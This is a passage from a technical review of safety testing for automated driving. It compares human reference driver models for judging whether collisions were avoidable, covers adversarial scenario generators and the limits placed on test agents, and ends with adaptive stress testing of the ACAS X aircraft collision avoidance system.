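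The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but partly by braking at movements that a person might reasonably ignore. It braked more than 2 s before the human driver in five events, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, an earlier comparison on ordinary motorway traffic, found the same tendency. Olleja and colleagues report that the model often braked there for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. A reference driver that slows down this early can make a later, sudden cut-in look avoidable when a competent person would have crashed.

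The sample favours the human drivers, because near-crashes are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash, so any model that sometimes fails will look worse. The study also left out events in which the driver steered away. It is still good evidence that the Japanese model is too lenient on fast cut-ins, since these were ordinary drivers, two-thirds of them under 35, not selected experts. The evidence that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too strict is weaker. To show that, a tester would need real crashes that competent drivers failed to avoid but the model avoids.

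### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, built a reference driver whose response time depends on urgency. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, whereas every real driver looks away from the road occasionally.

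Waymo fitted the response time to data from human drivers who were looking at the road. The response time increases linearly with how long the surprising event takes to unfold, so the modeled driver responds faster to a sudden event than to a gradual one. Waymo can move the line up or down to represent slower or faster human drivers. It uses a faster driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

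Unlike the regulation's models, NIEON can steer. The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This favors the reference model, because a human driver has to choose a direction without knowing how each choice will turn out. In Waymo's reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it drove the vehicle responding to another road user's mistake.

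Waymo runs its own system and the reference, NIEON, through the same scenarios and compares their totals of collisions and serious injuries, including the collisions that NIEON fails to avoid. The system has to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of related scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across its path. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the system to beat NIEON in every scenario.

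Before the comparison, Waymo checks that the scenarios can distinguish better drivers from worse ones. It runs several versions of NIEON with different response times and tests whether their failure rates differ significantly within each group of scenarios. If they don't, Waymo adds scenarios to that group. This resembles a pilot with designs of known quality, except that all the designs are versions of the reference driver. The check shows that the scenarios can separate drivers around NIEON's level, but two automated systems much faster than NIEON could still get the same score.

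Because Waymo chooses the response time, it also chooses how demanding its own test is. An outside reader can't judge a pass without knowing the response time used.

### How many generated collisions are attributable?

Xiao and colleagues also built a scenario generator, CARS (Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation), and put its collisions through the same replay. The main experiment tested a learned planner using recorded city traffic from Boston and Singapore.

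At every time step, CARS uses a classifier to score the surrounding vehicles on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, and find the one best placed to threaten the tested car. A new vehicle takes over as the test agent only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row, which happened in 12–16% of runs. A diffusion model, a neural network that produces realistic samples by gradually removing noise, then generates the agent's next two seconds of movement. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts that model to make the agent cause collisions.

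The group compared CARS with three other generators: STRIVE, which searches a learned model of traffic for accidents; SafeSim, which uses a diffusion model; and Bezier-CAT, which steers a vehicle along a curve to intercept the tested car. A simplified version of CARS used a less flexible distribution of movements. The table gives the share of each generator's collisions that each reference driver avoided. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the test agent exceeded set physical limits on acceleration, change in acceleration or cornering.

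| Generator | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, simplified | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

SafeSim had only 29 collisions, 13 of them attributable, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide (28% to 62%). In CARS, 362 of 408 collisions were attributable, with an interval of 85% to 91%, so the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

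CARS's lead grows if the test agent must also move in a physically possible way. When the group kept only attributable collisions with no infeasible time steps, CARS retained 352, STRIVE 3, and SafeSim and Bezier-CAT none. This filter is strict because one infeasible step disqualifies a whole run. When up to 10% of the steps in a run could be infeasible, SafeSim retained 8 and STRIVE 4.

It is less clear why CARS does so well. Xiao and colleagues say its training targets attributable collisions, but the reward they specify has no term for attribution. It rewards the agent for approaching and hitting the tested car, and penalises it for taking too long. Realistic movement is a more likely explanation. The simplified version differed only in how it represented possible movements, but its attributable share was about half as large and its motion was far less feasible.

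The group's replay method may also raise the shares. The replayed car follows its recorded path, and the simulator subtracts the reference driver's braking from the recorded speed. If the tested system was already slowing at 3 m/s² and the reference driver calls for 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², more than the reference driver could achieve alone. Olleja and colleagues avoided this by removing the original braking first. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7% a lower bound on the share of avoidable collisions because a driver who could also steer might avoid more, but that argument holds only if the replayed car stays within a real car's physical limits.

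The three reference drivers disagreed on 24% of the CARS collisions, so the verdict on those depended on the choice of reference. All three avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none avoided 2.2%. The Japanese model, which Olleja and colleagues found to brake late, failed to avoid 20.3%, compared with 11.3% for the Fuzzy Safety Model and 2.9% for RSS. A tester who reports only one of these figures leaves out an uncertainty larger than the sampling error.

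Changing the system under test made little difference to the attributable share. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, the share was 87.8% and 86.0% with two other planners and no retraining of CARS. Changing the type of road made a larger difference, with a share of 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at a German roundabout.

The fall at the roundabout may be due as much to the references as to the collisions. All three references can only brake along the path the car originally took. At a roundabout, vehicles often meet from the side, and a driver might avoid a crash by steering when braking would not help. The replay then classes an avoidable collision as unavoidable, and it is not counted against the design. Xiao and colleagues limit their claim to conflicts along the direction of travel for this reason. Their study also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, for whom the tester would need different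 assumptions.

### Rules that do not model a driver

Some testers use simple physics instead of a driver model. The *Teach-to-Crash* rule checks whether, in the last two seconds, the car had room to the side or enough clear road to stop. It needs no replay and, unlike the regulation's models, accounts for steering. However, it does not allow for reaction time, and the car may not have had time to move into the space beside it.

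Applying the two-second window literally creates another problem. When a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead, even controller A hits them about half a second later. The road was clear for most of the preceding two seconds, so the collision would count as avoidable. To prevent this, the tester would have to start the window when the hazard appears.

*Teach-to-Crash* classed 39.80% of its generated collisions as avoidable in one setup and 80.27% in the other, an average of 60.04%. The two setups used different rules for the tested car's speed, so the share depends heavily on how that car drives. The average is not comparable with the 88.7% for CARS, because the two methods define "avoidable" differently. *Teach-to-Crash* describes its thresholds as heuristic and the result as "weak evidence" that a collision exposes a fault the developers could correct.

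*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of whether driving models react to hazards in their path, takes a more careful approach. It classes a collision as unavoidable if the car, starting at its measured speed when the test begins, could not prevent it by braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path. This classification does not depend on the model under test. Unavoidable cases occurred only when the hazard was half a second ahead, where they made up 22% of samples in one dataset and 28% in the other. Excluding them changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points, because few collisions in the benchmark were unavoidable overall.

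### What a human reference hides

A human reference shows whether a design is worse than a competent driver, but it is much less useful for comparing designs that are both better than that driver. UNECE anticipates such designs in its regulation, where it expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

Suppose a third controller, C, reacts in 0.5 s and stops in 14.5 m, and the pedestrian's step-out distance is again spread evenly between 0 and 40 m. The table shows how often each controller fails, how often the failure is attributable under the 0.75 s reference driver, and how often immediate full braking would have avoided it.

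| Controller | All failures | Attributable under the human reference | Avoidable by immediate full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2 s) | 28% | 0% | 6% |
| C (0.5 s) | 36% | 0% | 14% |
| B (1.0 s) | 50% | 7% | 28% |

Under the human reference, no failures count against A or C, although C hits the pedestrian in 8% more of the runs. This filter also shrinks the difference between A and B from 22 percentage points to 7. No controller in this example could do better than brake immediately, so a filter with no reaction time removes only the scenarios in which no controller could avoid the collision, and it preserves the differences between the controllers.

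Comparing totals, as Waymo does, also preserves the difference between A and C. The reference driver would fail in 43% of these runs, so A is ahead by 15 points and C by 7. But a design can then make up for avoidable collisions by surviving scenarios in which the reference driver crashes. A design could fail in 10% of runs that any competent driver would survive and still come out ahead. Waymo's separate groups reduce this problem, because good results with vehicles can't compensate for poor ones with pedestrians, but good results can still hide avoidable collisions within a group.

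A tester can therefore count two kinds of failure from the same recordings. Attributable failures show where a design does worse than a competent driver. Physically avoidable failures show which of two good designs is better, and counting them requires only another replay.

The physical limit can also be the zero point of a strength scale. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) tests planners on 356 pairs of scenarios that follow the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. For each scenario, it finds the last moment at which braking at 6 m/s² would still prevent the collision, and tests the planner at that moment, 0.25 s before it and 0.5 s before it. To pass, the planner has to avoid the collision without raising a false alarm, so it can't pass by braking all the time. In the pedestrian example, these moments correspond to step-outs at 10.3 m, 13.1 m and 15.8 m. A fails only at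 the shortest distance, C fails at the two shortest, and B fails at all three.

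## Limiting what the test agent may do

Discarding unavoidable collisions after a test wastes the runs that produced them. A tester can avoid wasting many of those runs by limiting the test agent beforehand.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) argued for limiting what the test agent may do in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, after Behzadan and Munir had let their agent drive without restrictions. In examples from Behzadan and Munir's benchmark, the agent came up behind the tested car at high speed. The tested car could hardly avoid the collision, and on a real road the driver behind would be at fault, so the crash did not necessarily expose a weakness in the tested car.

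In one test, the agent drove the lead car on a straight highway and the tested controller drove the car behind it. The agent could only speed up or slow down, with acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s², and had to stay within a set speed range. Its reward increased as the time gap between the two cars shrank. Because the agent was always in front, it could cause a collision only by getting the tested car to run into it.

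The group tested two neural networks, one trained by imitating example driving and the other by reinforcement learning. Both aimed to keep a 2 s gap, and both had completed 10 hours of simulated driving behind a scripted lead car without a collision. The imitation controller had looked safer in that test because it never came closer than 23.8 m to the lead car, while the other came as close as 7.8 m. Against the adversarial agent, the imitation controller looked less safe than the other. The table shows the average number of collisions per training run of 2,500 episodes.

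| Speeds allowed to the agent | Imitation controller | Reinforcement learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The imitation controller crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 episodes and the other controller 16 times. The agent had learned to vary its speed until the follower was accelerating hard towards it and then brake as hard as it could. This exposed a flaw in the imitation controller, which kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded 2 s, even if the lead car was braking.

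A better follower could probably have avoided these collisions. On the most slippery road in the test, a car could brake at up to about 3.9 m/s². Suppose the lead car brakes at this limit from 35 to 12 m/s, and the follower starts at the same speed, 2 s (70 m) behind. The follower uses up about 23 m of the gap while braking, and another 23 m for each second it delays.

Raising the agent's top speed from 30 to 35 m/s reduced the imitation controller's collisions in both comparisons. A higher limit can't make the worst case milder, so the agent probably learned less well with a wider range of speeds to explore.

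### Kinds of hard limit

A hard limit forbids an action, whereas a soft penalty only discourages it. The table lists five kinds of hard limit, roughly from loosest to tightest.

| Limit | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motion that no real vehicle or person could make | Ramming, running red lights, stepping out 2 m ahead of a car |
| Traffic rules | Speeding, reversing on a highway, running red lights | Braking hard for no reason, merging with almost no gap |
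| Dependent on the current state | Particular moves when the tested car has no room for them | Traps made of several permitted moves |
| Learned model of traffic | Moves that are rare in recorded driving | Ordinary-looking moves that together leave no way out |
| Escape required | Situations in which no response could prevent a collision | Escapes that only a perfect driver would find |

The order is only rough because the limits exclude different behaviors. Requiring the agent to obey traffic rules stops it from running a red light, even when the tested car could avoid a crash, but still allows lawful maneuvers that leave the car no way to avoid one. Testers therefore often combine several limits.

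### Physical limits and traffic rules

Physical limits usually cover speed and acceleration, and sometimes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Without a limit on jerk, an agent can switch from full acceleration to full braking in a single time step, which lasted 40 ms in the simulation by Kuutti and colleagues.

These limits remove impossible attacks, which were common in some of the generators Xiao and colleagues compared. But physical limits don't rule out what the pedestrian does in the running example, since a person can easily step out 2 m in front of a car.

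Traffic rules exclude more, but the tester has to express them in a form that a program can check. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, wrote them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For example, the rule for a lead car on a highway was

G(v_min ≤ v ≤ v_lim),

where v is the agent's speed and G means "at every moment". Each formula also yields a number, called its robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and grows with the margin by which it does so.

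The tester ranks the rules by importance, and the agent receives its reward at the end of the run. If it has kept every rule, the reward is the robustness of the statement "the tested car broke its own safety requirement", which lies between −ρ and ρ for some fixed bound ρ. If it has broken a rule, the reward is −Mρ, where M is one plus the number of rules ranked below the most important broken rule. Breaking a rule therefore never gives a higher reward than keeping them all, and the agent can't gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one.

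In one experiment, the agent drove ahead of the tested car towards a yellow light. It had to keep to the speed limit and could not run a red light. The agent learned to clear the junction on yellow while the tested car braked too late and was still in the junction when the light turned red. After 247 training episodes, this worked in about 64% of runs. The failure was informative because the agent had broken no rule.

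This method teaches the rules through rewards, so an agent can break them while it is learning, and a poorly trained one may keep breaking them. A stricter alternative is to reject any trajectory that breaks a rule. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this with checks on road boundaries, traffic signals, vehicle dynamics and the spacing between vehicles.

A tester can also get rule-following opponents without writing any rules, by running the same driving software in every vehicle, as DoppelTest (Huai et al., 2023) does. If two copies collide, the software is at fault whichever copy caused the crash, provided that the starting positions left them room. However, the tested car never meets a mistake that its own software would not make. The approach also makes it awkward to compare designs, because a more cautious design faces more cautious opponents. A fair comparison would need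 the same software for the surrounding traffic in both tests.

### Limits that depend on the current state

Whether a move is reasonable can depend on where the tested car is. In another experiment by Qin and colleagues, the agent merged into the tested car's lane. They required the agent to be ahead of the tested car when it merged, because otherwise it could always drive into the car's side. Under this rule, the agent still caused a collision in 71% to 76% of episodes, depending on how long it had trained.

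The tester also has to decide how far ahead the agent must be before it may merge. In the group's cruise-control experiment, the safe distance was 4.7 m, measured between front bumpers, and the cars were 4.54 m long. If the tester used the same value here, a permitted merge could leave a gap of only 16 cm.

A state-dependent limit on the pedestrian could set a minimum step-out distance that changes with the car's speed. If the minimum is the stopping distance of the reference driver, who has a reaction time of 0.75 s, it is 17.3 m at 40 km/h and 6.4 m at 20 km/h. A fixed minimum of 17.3 m would be needlessly lenient on slow cars.

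### A learned model of normal traffic

Written rules cover only the situations the tester thought of. A model trained on recorded traffic can instead limit the agent to behaviour that resembles real driving.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, an accident generator that works this way. STRIVE's traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that represents each vehicle's possible future as a short list of numbers, called a code. One part of the network estimates how likely each code is, given the road and recent traffic. Another part, the decoder, turns codes into trajectories.

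STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the codes of all the surrounding vehicles together, by repeating three steps:

1. The decoder turns the current codes into trajectories, and the tested planner drives among them.
2. The method measures how close each vehicle comes to the tested car and gives the most weight to the vehicle and moment nearest to a collision.
3. It changes the codes to bring that vehicle closer, with penalties for unlikely codes, for straying far from the recorded scene, and for collisions between other vehicles.

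The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so a strong penalty for unlikely codes made it hard for any vehicle to hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues therefore cut the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle closest to a collision. The traffic model then restrains the bystanders much more than the attacker, although the decoder still makes the attacker move as a real vehicle could.

A second search checks whether the tested car could have avoided the collision. It keeps the other vehicles on the same trajectories and looks for an escape path that is likely under the traffic model. If it finds none, the tester discards the scenario. Against a simple rule-based planner, STRIVE produced collisions in 27.4% of scenarios, compared with 1.2% in the original recordings, and found an escape path in 86.8% of the collisions.

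To measure the traffic model's contribution, the group also compared STRIVE with a simpler method that lacks the model, using a car that replayed its recorded path. The simpler method had a solution rate of 73.4%, compared with 83.5% for STRIVE, and its attackers accelerated about twice as hard.

This search is a lenient test of whether a driver could avoid the collision, because it can use the whole future of the scene, while a driver has to react as events unfold. This may help explain why the reference driver used by Xiao and colleagues avoided only 7.3% of STRIVE's collisions. But the search can also miss an escape that exists, so some of the discarded scenarios may have been solvable.

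The generated scenarios could distinguish between two versions of the same planner. The original crashed in 68.6% of a held-out set, and a version tuned partly on such scenarios crashed in 51.4%. But the comparison is biased towards the tuned version, because STRIVE built the scenarios to defeat the original.

### Requiring that an escape remains

STRIVE checks for an escape only after it has found a collision. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, build the requirement into the agent's training. They define a function h(s) that is −1 if every other vehicle is farther from the tested car than a threshold distance, and a positive number if one is closer. The value of a state s is then

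V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t),

where π is a way of driving the tested car and s_t is the state at time t. The maximum finds the worst moment of a run, and the minimum finds the way of driving that makes this moment as harmless as possible. If V(s) is zero or less, the tested car can still keep clear of the others. The set of all such states is its *largest feasible region*.

In the pedestrian example, if the car only has to avoid contact and can only brake, this region contains every state in which the pedestrian is farther from the car than its braking distance. That distance is 9.0 m at 40 km/h and 2.2 m at 20 km/h.

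The edge is harder to calculate in traffic. Watching only the tested car would not be enough, because its failure to escape doesn't show that a better driver would have failed too. The group therefore trained two networks on a stock of safe and unsafe runs by several driving algorithms. One estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and driving as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from s to the next state s′, its training target is

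(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)},

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The other network estimates V(s). Its training penalises estimates above Q more heavily than estimates below it, which pulls V(s) down towards the value of the best action in the data.

The agent then learns from its adversarial reward when the tested car's current and next states are both inside the region. Otherwise, it learns to bring the car back inside.

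Chen and colleagues tested FREA at junctions in two simulated towns. Compared with the same learning method without the limit, it reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0% in one town and from 30.0% to 5.7% in the other. However, the "infeasible ratio", which measures how much the tested car was outside the region, was still 31% and 27%. The agent learns the limit through training, so it can still overstep it. The estimated edge of the region may also be wrong, and the group acknowledged that it shifts with the training settings because the recorded data are limited.

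### Feasible scenarios can still fail to discriminate

Chen and colleagues also tested two driving systems, an autopilot called Expert and a learned planner called PlanT. The table shows their collision rates against agents trained on Expert. The last column gives the number of runs a comparison needs, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Agent | Town | Expert | PlanT | Runs needed per design |
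|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Town05 | 36% | 61% | 59 |
| No limit | Town02 | 40% | 70% | 40 |
| FREA | Town05 | 4% | 10% | 280 |
| FREA | Town02 | 9% | 10% | about 13,500 |

The unlimited agent separated the two systems much better. Some of its collisions were probably unavoidable, and those may account for part of the gap, but FREA's agent was too weak to compare the systems efficiently. Chen and colleagues emphasise instead that FREA's results depend less on which system the agent trained against. Training against PlanT changed FREA's collision rates in Town02 by 5 to 7 points, and the unlimited agent's by 19 points. FREA's rates changed less partly because they were low and had little room to vary.

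A feasibility limit can also leave the agent too strong. A car travelling at 40 km/h can avoid a pedestrian who steps out 9.1 m ahead if it brakes instantly, so this scenario counts as feasible. But controllers A, C and B need 11.2, 14.5 and 20.1 m to stop, so all three hit the pedestrian. An agent that always chooses scenarios at the edge of the feasible region would therefore still saturate the test.

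The tester can prevent this by adding a margin to the edge. With a minimum step-out distance of 12 m, A always survives, but B and C can fail. At 17.3 m, only B can fail. The margin sets the agent's strength, and the right value depends on which designs the tester wants to distinguish.

### Combining a traffic model with an escape requirement

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a traffic model and a feasibility limit to each move the agent makes. The traffic model predicts a vehicle's next move much as a language model predicts the next word. Each move combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, which gives 3,969 possible moves.

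Twice a second, SaFeR takes the 20 agent moves to which the model assigns the highest probability. It estimates V for the state that would follow each move, using a network trained in much the same way as FREA's. Among the moves that leave the tested car an escape, it picks the one that brings the agent closest to that car. If no move leaves an escape, it picks the one with the lowest V.

The group first measured collisions with a car that replayed its recorded path without reacting. It then had a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, drive the car and measured the "solution rate", or how often the planner coped. The last column shows how far the agent's acceleration departed from recorded driving, so lower values are more realistic.

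| Version of SaFeR | Collision rate | Solution rate | Departure from real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 likeliest moves | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.471 |
| 20 likeliest moves | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.499 |
| 50 likeliest moves | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.630 |
| 100 likeliest moves | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.796 |
| 20 moves, no escape requirement | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.501 |

The escape requirement slightly reduces the number of collisions and greatly raises the solution rate. It barely affects realism, which depends on how many moves the agent can choose from. Increasing that number from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the collision rate, but increasing it further adds few collisions and makes the agent much less realistic.

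However, the solution rate depends on the planner. If DiffusionPlanner crashes, the scenario may have been impossible or the planner may have driven badly. The group also used DiffusionPlanner to collect some of the data for the feasibility network, so the network may be more accurate for this planner than for others. To find out whether the scenarios are fair, a tester would need to run several planners or a reference driver.

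### Hard limits that force a collision

The same mathematical tools can make an agent more dangerous. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses hard constraints to specify a collision, such as a rear-end or head-on crash. The constraints set the point of contact, the angle between the vehicles and the severity of the impact. A generative model starts with random noise and changes it in small steps into a realistic sequence of accelerations and turns. After each step, the method moves the sequence to the nearest one that meets the constraints.

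In tests on the nuScenes driving dataset, the constraints raised the collision rate from 8.2% to 46.4%. Steering the model towards collisions without them raised it to only 10.2%. The rate also varied with the tested planner, from 36.1% for one with explicit collision avoidance to 51.6% for a simple car-following model. These differences suggest that some of the collisions were avoidable, but Li and colleagues did not separate them from the unavoidable ones. Unlike SaFeR's constraint, which protects the tested car's ability to avoid a collision, CCFM's only makes the attack more precise.

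Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, go further by starting from the crash. Their method places a new vehicle in contact with the tested car and uses a model of recorded traffic to work out how the new vehicle could have got there. Every resulting scenario contains a collision, and only 10.2% of the inserted vehicles leave the road, compared with 62.3% for an earlier method of the same type. However, the method does not check whether the tested car could have avoided the crash, and realistic movement does not guarantee that it could. Training a driving agent on the scenarios reduced its collisions in difficult recorded traffic from 32% to 22%, so some of them are evidently useful.

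### Traps built from permitted moves

An agent can obey every limit on its individual moves and still cause a collision that the tested car cannot practically avoid. Suppose the merging agent cuts in 16 cm ahead of the tested car, with both travelling at 40 km/h, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The merging rule permits the cut-in, and the acceleration limit permits the braking. To avoid the collision, controller A would need a gap of about 1 m, the 0.75 s reference driver would need 7 m, and controller B would need about 10 m.

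Several vehicles can trap the tested car together. Rempe and colleagues give the example of a car squeezed by others on several sides, and their search for a solution is meant to detect such cases. Wang and colleagues create this pressure deliberately. One vehicle causes the collision, and up to two others, which don't touch the tested car, reduce the space it has to avoid the collision.

Every vehicle in that method has to pass checks on roads, signals, dynamics and spacing, but none of these checks requires that the tested car be able to avoid a collision. The checks also barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 92.6% of scenarios to 92.4%. The tested car was replaying a recorded path in those runs, so the figures do not show how many of the collisions a driver could have avoided. A tester who uses several attackers needs to check that the tested car can escape all of them at once.

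### Weaknesses that the limits hide

Tight limits can also hide real weaknesses. Both controllers in the study by Kuutti and colleagues had been trained at speeds of 17–30 m/s. The reinforcement learning controller never crashed when the agent had to stay within that range, but it crashed 16 times in tests that allowed the lead car to reach 35 m/s.

Limiting the agent to a model of normal traffic can also exclude rare behaviour. Real drivers sometimes fall asleep, run red lights or drive on the wrong side of the road, but the recordings may contain few or no examples. SaFeR's agent chooses from 20 of 3,969 possible moves, so it can make a rare move only if the model ranks that move among the likeliest. Requiring the agent to follow traffic rules excludes some dangerous behaviour even when it is common. In some of the fatal crashes that Waymo reconstructed, another road user had made a mistake,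 and a test with only law-abiding opponents would leave out many such crashes.

Physical limits and an escape requirement suffer less from this drawback. A driver who runs a red light but leaves the car room to brake is a reasonable test, although Chen and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that FREA's agents often break traffic rules. A tester could therefore keep the physical limits and the escape requirement in every test, and run separate sets of scenarios with and without the traffic rules. The tester would need to report the two sets of results separately, because a design that copes well with law-abiding drivers may do badly when someone runs a red light.

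## Making unlikely behaviour costly for the test agent

A hard limit treats all permitted actions alike, even those that are rare in real traffic. A tester can instead allow every action and penalise each one according to how unlikely it is. The agent can still make a pedestrian run at a car, but the penalty favours more ordinary ways of causing a collision.

The best-known method of this kind is adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision avoidance systems. An unlimited agent can almost always reach some failure, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely one.

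### The search and its reward

The tester needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model. The model gives p(x | s), the probability of action x when the simulation is in state s. An action here can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, a pilot's turn or an error in a sensor reading. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
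2. At each time step, the agent chooses an action and the system under test responds.
3. The simulator reports how probable the action was and whether a failure has occurred. If the run ends without one, it also reports how close the run came to failure.
4. The agent receives a reward and uses it to choose better actions in later runs.

The reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus, R, if the run ends in a failure
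- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, so the method uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum (log(ab) = log a + log b). The logarithm increases with its argument, so the failure path with the largest sum of log-probabilities is also the most probable.

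Until the agent finds a failure, the miss distance guides it by measuring how close each safe run came to one. The bonus is the same for every failure, so the agent gains nothing by making a crash more violent. After it finds a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more likely one.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a car and the run lasts four steps. At each step, the model gives a probability of 0.90 to walking on steadily, 0.09 to speeding up and 0.01 to running straight at the car. The bonus is 100.

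| Path | Outcome | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady throughout | misses by 3 m | 0.656 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| Speeds up once, otherwise steady | collision | 0.066 | −2.7 | 97.3 |
| Steady once, then runs at the car for three steps | collision | 0.0000009 | −13.9 | 86.1 |

The agent prefers the collision in which the pedestrian speeds up once, which is about 73,000 times as likely as the one in which the pedestrian runs at the car. The size of the bonus also matters. Without a bonus, the collision in which the pedestrian runs at the car would score −13.9 and the miss −3.4, so an agent that could find only that collision would choose the miss.

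A likelihood score can also separate designs that an unlimited agent scores the same. The worst-case score W(d) was 1 for every design, but the probability of the most likely failure can differ. Suppose that in the step-out example, step-outs become half as common for every 5 m closer to the car they happen. Controller A's most likely collision comes from a step-out at just under 11.2 m and controller B's from one at just under 20.1 m, so B's is about 3.4 times as likely.

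### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an onboard system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when there is a risk of collision. ACAS X has since become the standard successor to TCAS. The team defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

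The prototype was a compiled program that did not expose its internal state, so the agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It explored the possibilities with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and devotes more runs to the branches that have scored well.

For encounters between two aircraft, the probability model came from radar recordings. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, engineers built the models of that generation from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction from ACAS X, responding to the first after 5 s and to later ones after 3 s. The agent controlled how they flew before they responded, and could still change their speed and turns afterwards.

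The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not failure rates, because the group chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a conflict and the agent then searched for collisions. The search may also have missed failures in the remaining encounters. Still, random simulation with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

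One kind of failure exposed a real flaw in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. It coordinates them in pairs, and one aircraft sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. When three aircraft meet, one of them can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while the others pass above and below. In some encounters the agent found, all three received conflicting messages, so the system gave them all the same vertical rate. They followed it and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

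At the other extreme, no collision avoidance system could have prevented some of the failures. In these encounters, two aircraft approached in level flight at different altitudes, and just before they passed, one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. The pilots' delay and the limits of the aircraft left no time to respond. ACAS X could guard against this only by intervening earlier in many harmless encounters, which would produce more unnecessary alerts.

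Other failures are harder to classify. Some aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so by the time the pilot followed the instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft was on the wrong side of the other one. Some pilots first flew against the instruction and then complied, although ACAS X resolved most of these cases. In one encounter, an aircraft was caught between one below it and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any good response existed.

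The likelihood scores helped separate these cases. An example of the coordination failure had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ under the model, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the aircraft caught between two others. A gap this large is a useful guide to which failure deserves attention first, although a density is not the chance that an encounter will happen. Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand and did not count the failures in each group, so it is not known how many of the 43 failures exposed flaws that a designer could fix.

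### Why the most likely failure can still be uninformative

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 m/s. The agent controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. It found a collision from each of three starting arrangements, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road.

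The reward distinguished the two kinds of collision. On a scale where 0 means everyone behaved exactly as the model predicted, the best path to the collision caused by the car scored −1.7, and the best paths to the other two collisions scored −52 and −62. The pedestrian in the collision caused by the car had done little more than keep walking. But when a car drives well, the most likely failure may be one it could not have prevented, and the agent still receives its bonus for finding it.

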